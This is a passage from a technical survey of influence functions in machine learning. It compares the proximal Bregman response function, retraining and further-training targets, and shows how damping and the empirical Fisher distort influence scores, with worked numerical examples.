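At $e = 0$ this output rises at a rate of 0.5, so the influence estimate is $0.2 + 0.5e$.

| Added weight $e$ | Output under the PBRF | Linear prediction |
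|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.300 | −0.050 |
| −0.1 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.700 |

The undamped Hessian would give a rate of −2, so it would predict that extra weight on an example with a target of 0.7 pushes the output down from 0.2. Retraining by continuing on the real loss would give a third result, with the output reaching 0.7 for every $e$ above −1, including $e = 0$. The output would move only because training was finished, since the change in weight doesn't affect where it ends up.

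The table also shows that a score can be the exact derivative of the PBRF and still miss the PBRF itself when the weight changes a lot. In a larger dataset, full removal corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, and the removed example's two contributions to the objective then combine into

$$\frac1n D_m - \frac1n\,\ell(z_m,\theta) = -\frac1n\Big[\phi(u_m^s,y_m) + \nabla_u\phi(u_m^s,y_m)^\top(u_m-u_m^s)\Big].$$

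This is linear in the outputs, so the removed example no longer contributes curvature that penalizes a change in its own prediction. The influence score still includes that curvature, because $G$ is an average over all the examples, including the removed one. The same mismatch caused the leverage error in the four-point regression, where the undamped PBRF is identical to the classical response function.

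### Damping as a pull towards the current weights

The damping $\lambda$ sets the strength of the proximity penalty, so changing it changes the quantity that the score estimates. More accurate computation therefore can't identify a correct value for $\lambda$. Whoever uses the score has to choose it by deciding how far the weights may move.

Bae and colleagues note that for quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to penalizing squared distance from the starting point. A damped score then describes roughly how the model would react to a change in the data if it trained for a limited number of steps from its current weights, with stronger damping corresponding to fewer steps.

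Some choices that look purely computational also change the proximity penalty. LiSSA adds implicit damping when it stops before convergence, a result Bae and colleagues credit to Vicol and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues set the damping separately in each layer, at a tenth of the average eigenvalue of that layer's curvature approximation, so their proximity penalty is stronger in layers with higher average curvature.

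The penalty also depends on how a network represents its function. The weights $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0.1$ give the same output on every input as $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.2$. Without damping, the training example's influence on its own loss is 0.25 for both. With damping of 1, it is 0.200 for the first pair and 0.127 for the second. The divergence compares predictions, so it doesn't depend on how the network splits the factor of 0.2 between the two weights, but the distance the weights move does. Light damping keeps this dependence small along directions that the predictions constrain well, but not along nearly flat ones, where $\lambda$ provides most of the resistance to movement.

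### Five differences from retraining

To explain why influence estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining, Bae and colleagues built a series of calculations that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with a practical influence estimate, changing one thing at each step. They call the first three differences "gaps" because they come from changing the question, and the last two "errors" because they come from answering the new question inexactly.

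The warm-start gap arises because an influence estimate describes the neighbourhood of the trained weights, whereas leave-one-out retraining usually begins from the initial weights. With a strongly convex loss, both starting points lead to the same minimum. An overparameterised network has many minima, and gradient descent tends to finish near where it started, so the two starting points can lead to different minima.

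**Proximity gap.** Adding the penalty on weight changes keeps the retrained model closer to $\theta^s$ than ordinary training would.

**Non-convergence gap.** The divergence replaces the training loss, which removes the effect of simply training for longer.

**Linearisation error.** The influence estimate extrapolates the PBRF along a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = 1/n$.

**Solver error.** LiSSA solves the linear system only approximately.

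For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and ran every calculation in the chain. They retrained from scratch from the original initial weights, using the original batch order for the original number of epochs, which reduces the noise from random seeds. The other optimisations started from $\theta^s$ and ran for half as many epochs as the original training. Each entry below is the average distance between the training-set outputs of two neighbouring calculations. Entries can be compared only within a column.

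| Difference | Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. In the image models, the two errors were far smaller than the gaps. They were relatively larger in the transformer, which models text from newspaper articles, at about a sixth and a ninth of its smallest gap. The transformer is the most similar of these models to the language models that influence functions are now applied to, though it has only two layers and two attention heads.

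In further experiments with a multilayer perceptron, wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. The close match between influence scores and the PBRF for single examples does not carry over to large removals, such as those in tests based on the linear datamodelling score, which often leave out half the data at once.

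### How well scores match each target

Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change under three of these calculations. The first three columns of numbers below are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation with the PBRF. All five models trained on a tenth of MNIST.

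| Model | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF | PBRF (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The contrast between the PBRF and retraining is clear, but the individual retraining correlations mean little. With 20 points, unrelated quantities give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. The −0.55 is not good evidence that scores are inversely related to the effects of retraining, since the rank correlation for the same comparison is 0.01, and an appendix reports −0.10 for a multilayer perceptron on the same dataset. Agreement with the PBRF is also less uniform than the Pearson correlations suggest. For LeNet, the rank correlation is only 0.52, so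 a few large effects probably account for much of the Pearson correlation of 0.93.

These scores already used $G$. By the derivation above, they are the exact derivative of the PBRF, so a high correlation shows that the solver worked and that the PBRF is close to linear over a step of $1/n$. It does not show that $G$ is a good substitute for the Hessian. Bae and colleagues repeated the test on multilayer perceptrons with scores from the Hessian. Across four datasets, the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for $G$. Some drop was expected, because the Hessian is the wrong matrix for the PBRF, but its modest size suggests that $R$ had only a limited effect on scores in these small networks, most of which had trained for 1,000 epochs.

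Grosse and colleagues tested their approximations against the PBRF. They compared scores for 500 training examples with the PBRF, using networks small enough for the objective to be optimised accurately and a language model with 810 million parameters. For the language model, they had to approximate the PBRF by running many optimiser steps. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than gradient similarity. The comparison between EK-FAC and LiSSA is informative because both approximate the same inverse. Gradient similarity was at a disadvantage because $G$ is built into the PBRF.

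### Did the target move to fit the method?

An obvious objection is that Bae and colleagues found a quantity that influence functions do predict only after influence functions had failed to predict the results of retraining. Wei and colleagues raise a version of this objection when they call the Bregman objective non-standard and tailored to influence functions. The history supports them, since the influence formula came before the response function. A retraining experiment also matches something a developer could do with a dataset, whereas nobody trains a model on the proximal Bregman objective except to check influence scores.

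Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not depend on exact retraining. Finding mislabelled data, for instance, requires a ranking that puts bad labels near the top. They randomly relabelled a tenth of the examples in a small digit dataset and simulated a person checking examples in order of influence. Rankings from influence functions and from the PBRF both helped find the wrong labels. This supports the claim that the PBRF is useful, but the test is weak for choosing between targets, because mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients and many different scores will rank them highly.

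Their argument is stronger for the non-convergence gap. In the two-weight network, continued training takes the output to 0.7 with or without extra weight on the example, so comparing the retrained model with the original would wrongly attribute this change to the example. To correct for this, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with the full dataset and once without the example, and kept only the difference between the two results. On the four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with scores from the Hessian, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for uncorrected retraining from the trained weights. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from a flaw in the comparison. This conclusion does not require accepting the PBRF as the right target, because the correction uses the ordinary training loss and no Bregman divergence.

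The other two gaps are harder to dismiss. A company deciding whether to license a dataset, or an investigator asking whether a model would have acquired some behaviour without certain documents, needs to know what training from scratch would produce. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from those documents, and its penalties keep the result close to that model. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of the model's representations. Their experiments test how accurately the scores match the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures training.

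### Further training as the target

Wei and colleagues propose a target for influence estimates when only the finished model is available, for example from a public repository. One continues training from the final parameters, both on the full dataset and on the dataset without the example, and averages the difference in the query over many random seeds. This resembles the two-run correction above, with the averaging added. They describe the result as the model's sensitivity to an example, which differs from the example's contribution to the original training.

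Under this target, the usual formula lacks a term when training has stopped early. Let $\Delta$ be the parameter change that further training on the full dataset would produce. Wei and colleagues show that, to a second-order approximation of the loss, reducing the example's weight by $\epsilon$ changes the result of further training by about

$$\epsilon\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta^s) + \nabla^2\ell(z_m,\theta^s)\,\Delta\Big].$$

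The expression in brackets estimates the example's gradient at the point that further training would reach. Existing influence methods drop the second term, and replacing $H$ with $G$ is a further approximation. The two-weight network shows how much the second term can matter. With $G$ in place of the Hessians and damping close to zero, further training raises the output by 0.5, the expression in brackets is zero, and the example has no influence. This is correct for the target, since further training fits the example perfectly whatever positive weight it has. The PBRF gives a rate of 0.5 for the same example.

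Wei and colleagues compared scores from eight attribution methods with the effects of further training on tables of numbers, images and text, averaging over 100 seeds. Gradient similarity matched closely at first but became less accurate as training went on. Scores that used $G$ with conjugate gradients or LiSSA held steady or improved over time, but never matched as well as gradient similarity did at its best. This is consistent with damping acting as a limit on training time, because very strong damping reduces the score to gradient similarity. Wei and colleagues also found that damping of 0.01 agreed better with further training than the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues had used. Every method matched much less well for the image and text classifiers than on the tables. The damped Gauss-Newton score thus approximates the PBRF accurately but, for these larger models, is a poor estimate of the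 closely related effect of further training.

### Distributions over training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw and asks how the distribution of trained models changes when an example is removed. The query's average is only one feature of that distribution. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions far more variable from run to run.

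They blame noise between runs for the poor match with leave-one-out retraining, which they describe as "not broken, just noisy". Bae and colleagues give a different diagnosis, and there is evidence for both. The two-run correction raised the correlations without any averaging over seeds, which suggests that the estimate and retraining answer different questions. The evidence for noise is that Wei and colleagues found that agreement with further training rose with the number of seeds for every method.

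The distributional target also leads back to a different matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through every step of a training run to find how the final weights depend on one example's weight. They prove that if training converges to a local minimum, with suitably shrinking step sizes and further conditions on the loss near the minimum, the result approaches

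$$H^{+}\,\nabla\ell(z_m) + \text{a component along directions in which } H \text{ is zero},$$

where $H^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves out the rest. The matrix is the Hessian of the real training loss. At a local minimum it has no negative eigenvalues, so the theorem avoids the worst problem of inverting it. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the query. Near the end of a run that really converges, this gives the classical formula a justification without convexity. If training stops early, the theorem does not apply, whereas the derivation of the PBRF still does.

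The correct curvature matrix therefore depends on the target. $G + \lambda I$ is exact for the PBRF, the Hessian is exact for the limit of a converged run, and $G$ approximates the Hessian only to the extent that $R$ is small. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate two sources of disagreement between scores. Two methods may estimate different quantities, or the same quantity with different accuracy. To isolate the first source, they used a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, for which they could compute each quantity accurately. The ranking of examples by the effect of a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the inverse-Hessian response. Since $G$ and $H$ coincide for logistic regression, the choice between them did not contribute to the disagreement.

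Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should test an influence method against the quantity it estimates. The choice of reference is decisive when comparing curvature matrices, because a test against the PBRF favours $G$ by construction, while a test against retraining combines the effect of the matrix with the three gaps, any of which may be much larger than that effect.

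## How does the empirical Fisher differ from the true Fisher?

The empirical Fisher uses each example's gradient at its training label, whereas the true Fisher averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher is easier to compute, but it measures how much gradients vary between examples, which matches the curvature of the loss only under conditions that large networks rarely meet. When a model fits some examples much better than others, inverting the empirical Fisher exaggerates the influence of the well-fitted ones. In a model with more parameters than examples, this inversion can give every training example the same influence on itself.

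### Training labels in place of sampled ones

For a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, the empirical Fisher is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)^\top.$$

Each gradient is $J_i^\top g_i$, where $J_i$ is the output Jacobian and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss at the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix and both Fishers therefore have the form $\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top M_i J_i$ and differ only in the small matrix $M_i$:

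| Matrix | $M_i$ |
|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ | the output Hessian |
| True Fisher $F$ | the average of $gg^\top$ over labels drawn from the model |
| Empirical Fisher $\hat F$ | $g_i g_i^\top$ at the training label |

For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, $G$ and $F$ are equal. $\hat F$ uses each example's training label rather than a label drawn from the model's predictions, so, as Kunstner and colleagues stress, it is not an estimate of $F$. $\hat F$ therefore need not approach $F$ as more data is collected.

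The empirical Fisher $\hat F$ is convenient because it needs no backward pass beyond those that influence methods already use to compute the training gradients. Martens adds that its rank is at most the number of examples, which can make it easier to work with, and that it can be computed for losses with no obvious probability model. He also complains that papers often call it the Fisher, or even the Gauss-Newton matrix. The same confusion appears in software. Kunstner and colleagues found third-party versions of K-FAC that use training labels, and the 2018 paper that introduced EK-FAC also used them. One has to check where a program's labels come from to know which matrix it inverts.

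A three-class softmax classifier illustrates how much the matrices can differ. Suppose it predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the first class is correct. The output Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2 = 0.46$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is $g = (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, so the trace of $gg^\top$ is $0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14$.

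| Predicted probabilities | Training label | Trace, true Fisher | Trace, empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | first class | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | second class | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | third class | 0.46 | 1.34 |
| (0.99, 0.006, 0.004) | first class | 0.0198 | 0.00015 |
| (0.99, 0.006, 0.004) | second class | 0.0198 | 1.97 |

Weighting the first three empirical values by the predicted probabilities gives $0.7 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 1.14 + 0.1 \times 1.34 = 0.46$, the true value. The errors would therefore average out over many similar inputs if 70% had the first label, 20% the second and 10% the third. But when a network has learned its training labels almost perfectly, all its training examples resemble the fourth row, where the empirical trace is about 130 times too small.

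The matrices also differ in which directions have curvature. Raising the second output by 1 and lowering the third by 2 moves probability between two wrong classes. The output Hessian has a curvature of 0.6 in this direction, but the empirical Fisher has zero curvature there because the gradient is perpendicular to that direction.

### How the distortion changes a ranking

If $\hat F$ were too small by the same factor everywhere, undamped influence scores would keep their order. The factor varies between examples, however, and therefore between directions. Take a linear model with two weights and squared error. One training input is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), so each example involves only one weight. Training has stopped early, with residuals (prediction minus label) of 0.1 and 1. Then

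$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.005 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$G$ is the exact Hessian here, and its inverse scales the gradient equally for both weights. The inverse of $\hat F$ scales it by 200 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so the direction of the well-fitted example counts 100 times as much as the other. For a query with gradient (1, 1), the two examples get scores of 0.2 and 2 with $G$, but 20 and 2 with $\hat F$. The well-fitted example should have a tenth of the other's influence, but $\hat F$ gives it ten times as much.

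The problem can also arise without early stopping. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, consider estimating the mean of some data by minimising half the average squared distance to the data points. The Hessian is the identity, while $\hat F$ at the minimum is the covariance matrix of the data, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 10 in one coordinate and 0.1 in another. Using $\hat F$ in place of the Hessian then makes the estimated effect of removing a point 100 times too small in the first coordinate of the mean and 100 times too large in the second.

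Martens gives an even smaller example, a model with one weight and loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. Its true Fisher is 1 everywhere, but its empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is zero at the minimum. An optimiser that divides the gradient by the empirical Fisher takes steps proportional to $1/\theta$, so its steps grow as it approaches the minimum.

### When the two matrices agree

Kunstner and colleagues examine two arguments for the empirical Fisher. One is that it is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix. As explained earlier, this holds when the softmax counts as part of the network and the loss is $-\log b$, where $b$ is the predicted probability of the training label. But a Gauss-Newton matrix is useful because the part of the Hessian that it leaves out shrinks as the slope of the loss at the outputs approaches zero. The slope of $-\log b$ is $-1/b$, which never gets there. With squared error and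 residuals $r_i$,

$$\hat F = \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\, J_i^\top J_i,$$

so as the fit becomes perfect, $\hat F$ goes to zero while the Hessian approaches $G$. Kunstner and colleagues propose reserving the name Gauss-Newton for cases in which the slope of the loss at the outputs can reach zero.

The other argument, that the matrices converge near a minimum, depends on the model's predictions matching the true distribution of labels. The model must be able to represent that distribution, and there must be enough data for training to find it. The same condition brings $F$ close to the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clusters. When the clusters had the same covariance, as logistic regression implicitly assumes, the empirical Fisher approximated the true one well at the minimum, and the model classified 73% of the points correctly.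 When the covariances differed, the approximation was badly wrong, even though the models classified at least 85% correctly, so high accuracy is no evidence that the matrices agree.

A deep network flexible enough to represent the true distribution can also fit nearly every training label. With cross-entropy, the curvature and the empirical Fisher then both shrink, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster. In a two-class classifier with one output that gives the training label probability $p$, the true Fisher weights the example by $p(1-p)$ and the empirical Fisher by $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.99$, the weights are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

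Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) state a stricter version of the objection in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. Each training input has one fixed label, so a model matches the training distribution exactly only if it gives that label a probability of 1, which softmax cannot do with finite weights. This rules out agreement on each input, but errors can still cancel in the average over many inputs. The objection is therefore stronger for a classifier that has memorised its data than for a model whose predictions remain uncertain and well calibrated.

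Measurements on real networks are more favourable to the empirical Fisher than these examples suggest. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports a correlation of up to 0.999 between entries of the Hessian and of the gradient covariance in trained, fully connected networks. Thomas and colleagues computed $H$, $F$ and $\hat F$ exactly for small networks on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Soon after the start of training, the matrices had a very high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two matrices, each treated as one long vector). $F$ and $H$ were also close in size, while $\hat F$ was larger. Despite the high cosine similarity, $F$ and $\hat F$ could differ greatly in absolute terms when the training loss was low.

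Two matrices can be very similar even when their inverses are not. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.0001) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but their inverses differ by a factor of 100 in the second direction. Correlations and cosines mostly reflect the largest entries, whereas an influence score depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues. This argument does not fully rebut the evidence in *A Diffusion Theory*, which found the match especially close along flat directions, where the eigenvalues are small.

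Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient covariance with the Hessian more directly and found that their eigenvectors are similar but not identical. Within a fully connected layer, the gradient covariance along the Hessian's eigenvectors followed a power of the eigenvalue, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error, which makes the covariance roughly a rescaled Hessian, and larger for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.5, curvatures that span a factor of 10,000 become variances that span a factor of a million, so inverting the covariance gives flat directions too much weight.

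### Why every training example can get the same self-score

The effect on influence scores is easiest to see when the training examples serve as queries. Suppose that the $n$ training gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. There is then a direction $v_i$ in parameter space whose dot product with the gradient of example $i$ is $n$ and with every other training gradient is 0. Multiplying it by the empirical Fisher gives

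$$\hat F v_i = \frac1n \sum_j \nabla\ell(z_j)\,\big(\nabla\ell(z_j)^\top v_i\big) = \nabla\ell(z_i).$$

So $v_i$ solves the linear system for example $i$. If there are more parameters than examples, $\hat F$ has no ordinary inverse and the system has many solutions, but all of them give the same scores between training examples, and so does the limit of vanishing damping. With example $j$ as the query, the score is

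$$\nabla\ell(z_j)^\top \hat F^{+}\,\nabla\ell(z_i) = \nabla\ell(z_j)^\top v_i = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } j = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every training example therefore has a self-influence of exactly $n$ and no influence on any other. Dividing by $n$ gives the predicted effect of removing an example, which is that its own loss would rise by 1. This prediction is the same for a typical image and a mislabelled one, and multiplying the loss by a thousand would not change it. Zhang and colleagues also note that the Hessian scales with the loss, but products of two gradients scale with its square, so the two cannot be proportional in general without a constant that depends on the units of the loss.

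The same argument works for $G$ if the gradients of all the outputs on all the training inputs are independent. One then chooses a direction along which the outputs on input $i$ change by $n w$, where $w$ satisfies $M_i w = g_i$, and the outputs on every other training input do not change. The self-score is $n\,g_i^\top w$. For squared error, $M_i$ is the identity, so $w = g_i$ and the self-score is $n$ times the squared residual. For softmax, let $p$ now be the probability of the training label. The solution is $w = -e_y/p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the label's position and zeros elsewhere, and the self-score becomes

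$$n\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $G$, a training example whose label has probability 0.99 gets a self-score of $0.01n$, and one whose label has probability 0.01 gets $99n$. Self-scores are the same for every example only with the empirical Fisher. Both matrices give scores of zero between different training examples, because the model has so many parameters.

The early-stopped two-weight network from the earlier sections has one example and an error of −0.5. Without damping, the example's self-score with $G$ is the squared error, 0.25. With $\hat F$ it is 1, as it would be for any non-zero error.

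Losing this variation matters because self-influence is often used to look for bad labels. *DiffInf* (2026), which applies it to images of faces, relies on mislabelled examples keeping large gradients late in training and therefore having higher self-influence than other examples, so it cannot find them if every example has the same score. *TICDA* (2026) notes that in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights), self-influence is an example's leverage times its squared residual. With the empirical Fisher, self-influence is only a leverage, computed from the loss gradients, and it equals 1 for every example when those gradients are linearly independent.

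### Repairing the matrix

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, found the same pattern in optimisation. Natural gradient descent multiplies the training gradient by the inverse of the true Fisher before each step. Replacing the true Fisher with the undamped empirical Fisher makes each step lower the loss of every example in the batch by the same amount, to first order. Well-fitted examples have tiny gradients, so lowering their loss by that amount takes a large move along those gradients, and these examples dominate the step.

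Their repair divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its slope at the outputs:

$$\hat F^\star = \frac1n\sum_i \frac{\nabla\ell(z_i)\,\nabla\ell(z_i)^\top}{\|g_i\|^2}.$$

The output slopes are available during the backward pass, so the repair adds almost no computation. For squared error with a single output, the division cancels the squared residual and leaves exactly $G$. When the training gradients are independent, the self-score becomes $n\|g_i\|^2$. The table below gives self-scores divided by $n$ for a two-class classifier with one output.

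| Probability of the training label | Gauss-Newton | Empirical Fisher | Improved empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 0.98 |

The repair restores the order of the examples but does not reproduce $G$ for classification. It weights every example's output gradient equally, while the true Fisher weights it by $p(1-p)$. The repair therefore overstates the curvature from confident predictions, which the empirical Fisher understates.

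In practice the improvement was large. Wu and colleagues tested 15 tasks, most of which involved fine-tuning the language model T5 by training a small number of added parameters. At most stages of training, the empirical Fisher's update was further from the exact natural gradient than the plain gradient was, while the repaired matrix came closer than either. It also beat a true Fisher estimated with one sampled label per example. On an image classification task with 100 classes, the optimisers reached the following test accuracies with almost no damping:

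| Optimiser | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 31.0 |
| Plain gradient descent | 91.3 |
| True Fisher, one sampled label per example | 92.8 |
| Improved empirical Fisher | 94.3 |

These experiments measure the quality of training steps, which are computed by multiplying the inverse matrix by the summed gradient of a batch. An influence score instead uses the gradients of one training example and one query, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the repair improves such scores.

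### What damping, projection and new queries change

Practical influence methods rarely use the undamped matrix on full gradients with training examples as queries, so the constant self-score is an extreme case. Damping removes it. If the training gradients are perpendicular to one another, the self-score with damping $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{n\,\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|^2}{\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|^2 + n\lambda}.$$

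With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and damping of $\lambda = 0.001$, gradients with squared lengths of 0.01, 1 and 100 have scores of about 10, 500 and 990. The score of a small gradient is close to its squared length divided by $\lambda$, which is gradient similarity up to a constant factor, while the scores of large gradients all approach $n$.

Damping also restores the order in the linear model with two examples, for the query with gradient (1, 1):

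| Damping | Well-fitted example, $\hat F$ | Well-fitted example, $G$ | Badly fitted example, either matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 6.67 | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The two examples tie at damping of 0.05, ten times the smaller eigenvalue of $\hat F$, and only heavier damping puts them in the right order. Damping that heavy provides most of the curvature along the well-fitted direction, so the empirical Fisher contributes little to the correct order. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in optimisation, where the empirical Fisher could beat the plain gradient with well-chosen damping, but the best value changed greatly between tasks and stages of training.

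Yao and colleagues estimated the empirical Fisher for about 600 million parameters from 32 examples, and it had little effect on their influence scores. The examples' gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.002. Multiplying a query gradient by the damped inverse barely changed its direction (the cosine between the original and the result was 0.987), so the scores were close to gradient similarity. The usual checks did not reveal this, because the solver was accurate and rankings from separate sets of 32 examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. The rankings were stable because damping dominated both estimates. A true Fisher computed from so few examples would also miss most directions, so part of this failure comes from the sample size and not from the labels.

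Attribution methods also commonly project gradients to fewer dimensions. TrackStar, which Sindlinger and colleagues tested on language models, inverts a matrix built from products of projected gradients. If the projected gradients have $k$ dimensions and $k$ is smaller than $n$, they cannot all be linearly independent. When they span all $k$ dimensions, the undamped self-scores average $k$ but differ between examples, and examples with larger gradients tend to score higher.

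Hu, Hu and colleagues (*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, 2026) prove that, without damping, a projection can preserve all the scores only if it has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix. When the gradients are linearly independent, that rank is $n$, so any projection to fewer dimensions changes the scores. This change is an advantage for the empirical Fisher, because its exact self-scores carry no information about the examples.

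Projection does not correct the weighting by squared residuals, though. In the mean-estimation example, the empirical Fisher is wrong by a factor of 100 in each direction, even with only two parameters and unlimited data. The weighting is harmless when the residuals are about equally large in every direction. Thomas and colleagues show that in linear regression with equal, independent noise in every output, the empirical Fisher at the true parameters is proportional to the Hessian, so both give the same ranking without damping.

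New queries are the normal use of influence functions, and for them the scores are no longer constant or zero. If the training gradients are independent, one can write the query gradient as

$$\nabla f = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla\ell(z_i) + \text{a part perpendicular to every training gradient}.$$

With the pseudo-inverse of the empirical Fisher $\hat F$, example $i$ gets a score of $n c_i$, where $c_i$ is the coefficient on its gradient in a least-squares reconstruction of the query's gradient from the training gradients. These scores can pick out relevant examples, but shrinking an example's gradient tenfold makes its coefficient ten times larger. For squared error with one output, if the gradients of all the training outputs are independent, the score with $\hat F$ equals the score with $G$ divided by the squared residual. For a two-class classifier, it equals the score with $G$ times $p/(1-p)$.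 The constant self-score is therefore not visible when the queries are new, but its cause still affects the scores.

### The empirical Fisher as gradient noise

Both Kunstner and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues argue that the matrix describes noise. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient of a randomly chosen example, then

$$\hat F = \Sigma + \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top,$$

and at a minimum, where $\nabla L = 0$, the two are equal. An optimiser that learns from random batches can benefit from taking smaller steps in noisy directions, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this may explain why methods based on the empirical Fisher often train well. Thomas and colleagues avoid the name altogether and call it a noise matrix.

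Noise and curvature play different parts in the Takeuchi information criterion, a 1976 estimate of how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data:

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H^{-1}\hat F\big) = \frac1n\cdot\frac1n\sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i).$$

When both matrices come from the training data, the right-hand side is the average predicted rise in an example's loss when that example is removed. Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices on test data for small networks and found that the criterion predicted the gap between training and test loss very well. The trace of the Hessian alone was a much worse predictor, while replacing $H$ with the true Fisher lost almost no accuracy. Inverting $\hat F$ instead would make the criterion equal to the rank of $\hat F$ divided by $n$, which is 1 for any model whose training gradients are linearly independent.

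Continual learning provides some evidence in favour of the empirical Fisher. Elastic weight consolidation trains a network on a series of tasks, using a Fisher matrix to penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier ones. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the field has largely missed Kunstner and colleagues' advice, and that its most common calculation is even cruder than the empirical Fisher. Yet in *Fishers for Free?* (2025), squared gradients accumulated by the optimiser during training did slightly better than the Fisher in all three settings tested. The elastic weight consolidation penalty multiplies by the matrix, so an entry that is 100 times too small only leaves a parameter freer to move. The same error in an influence score makes a direction count 100 times too much, because the score divides by the matrix.

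## What changes for language models, diffusion models and preference losses?

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ depends on where one divides the computation into a network and a loss, so this choice also affects what the influence score measures. For an ordinary classifier, the division comes just before the softmax, and few papers discuss it. The choice is less obvious for language models, which make a prediction for every token; for diffusion models, which average each image's loss over many draws of noise; and for preference losses, which compare two whole responses.

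### Where the network ends

The loss on an example is $\ell(\theta) = h(f(\theta))$, where $f$ is the part treated as the network and $h$ is the part treated as the loss. $G$ linearises $f$ and keeps the curvature of $h$. If everything is treated as the loss, then $f(\theta) = \theta$, which is already linear, so $G$ is the full Hessian. Treating everything as the network makes $h$ the identity, so its second derivative and $G$ are both zero.

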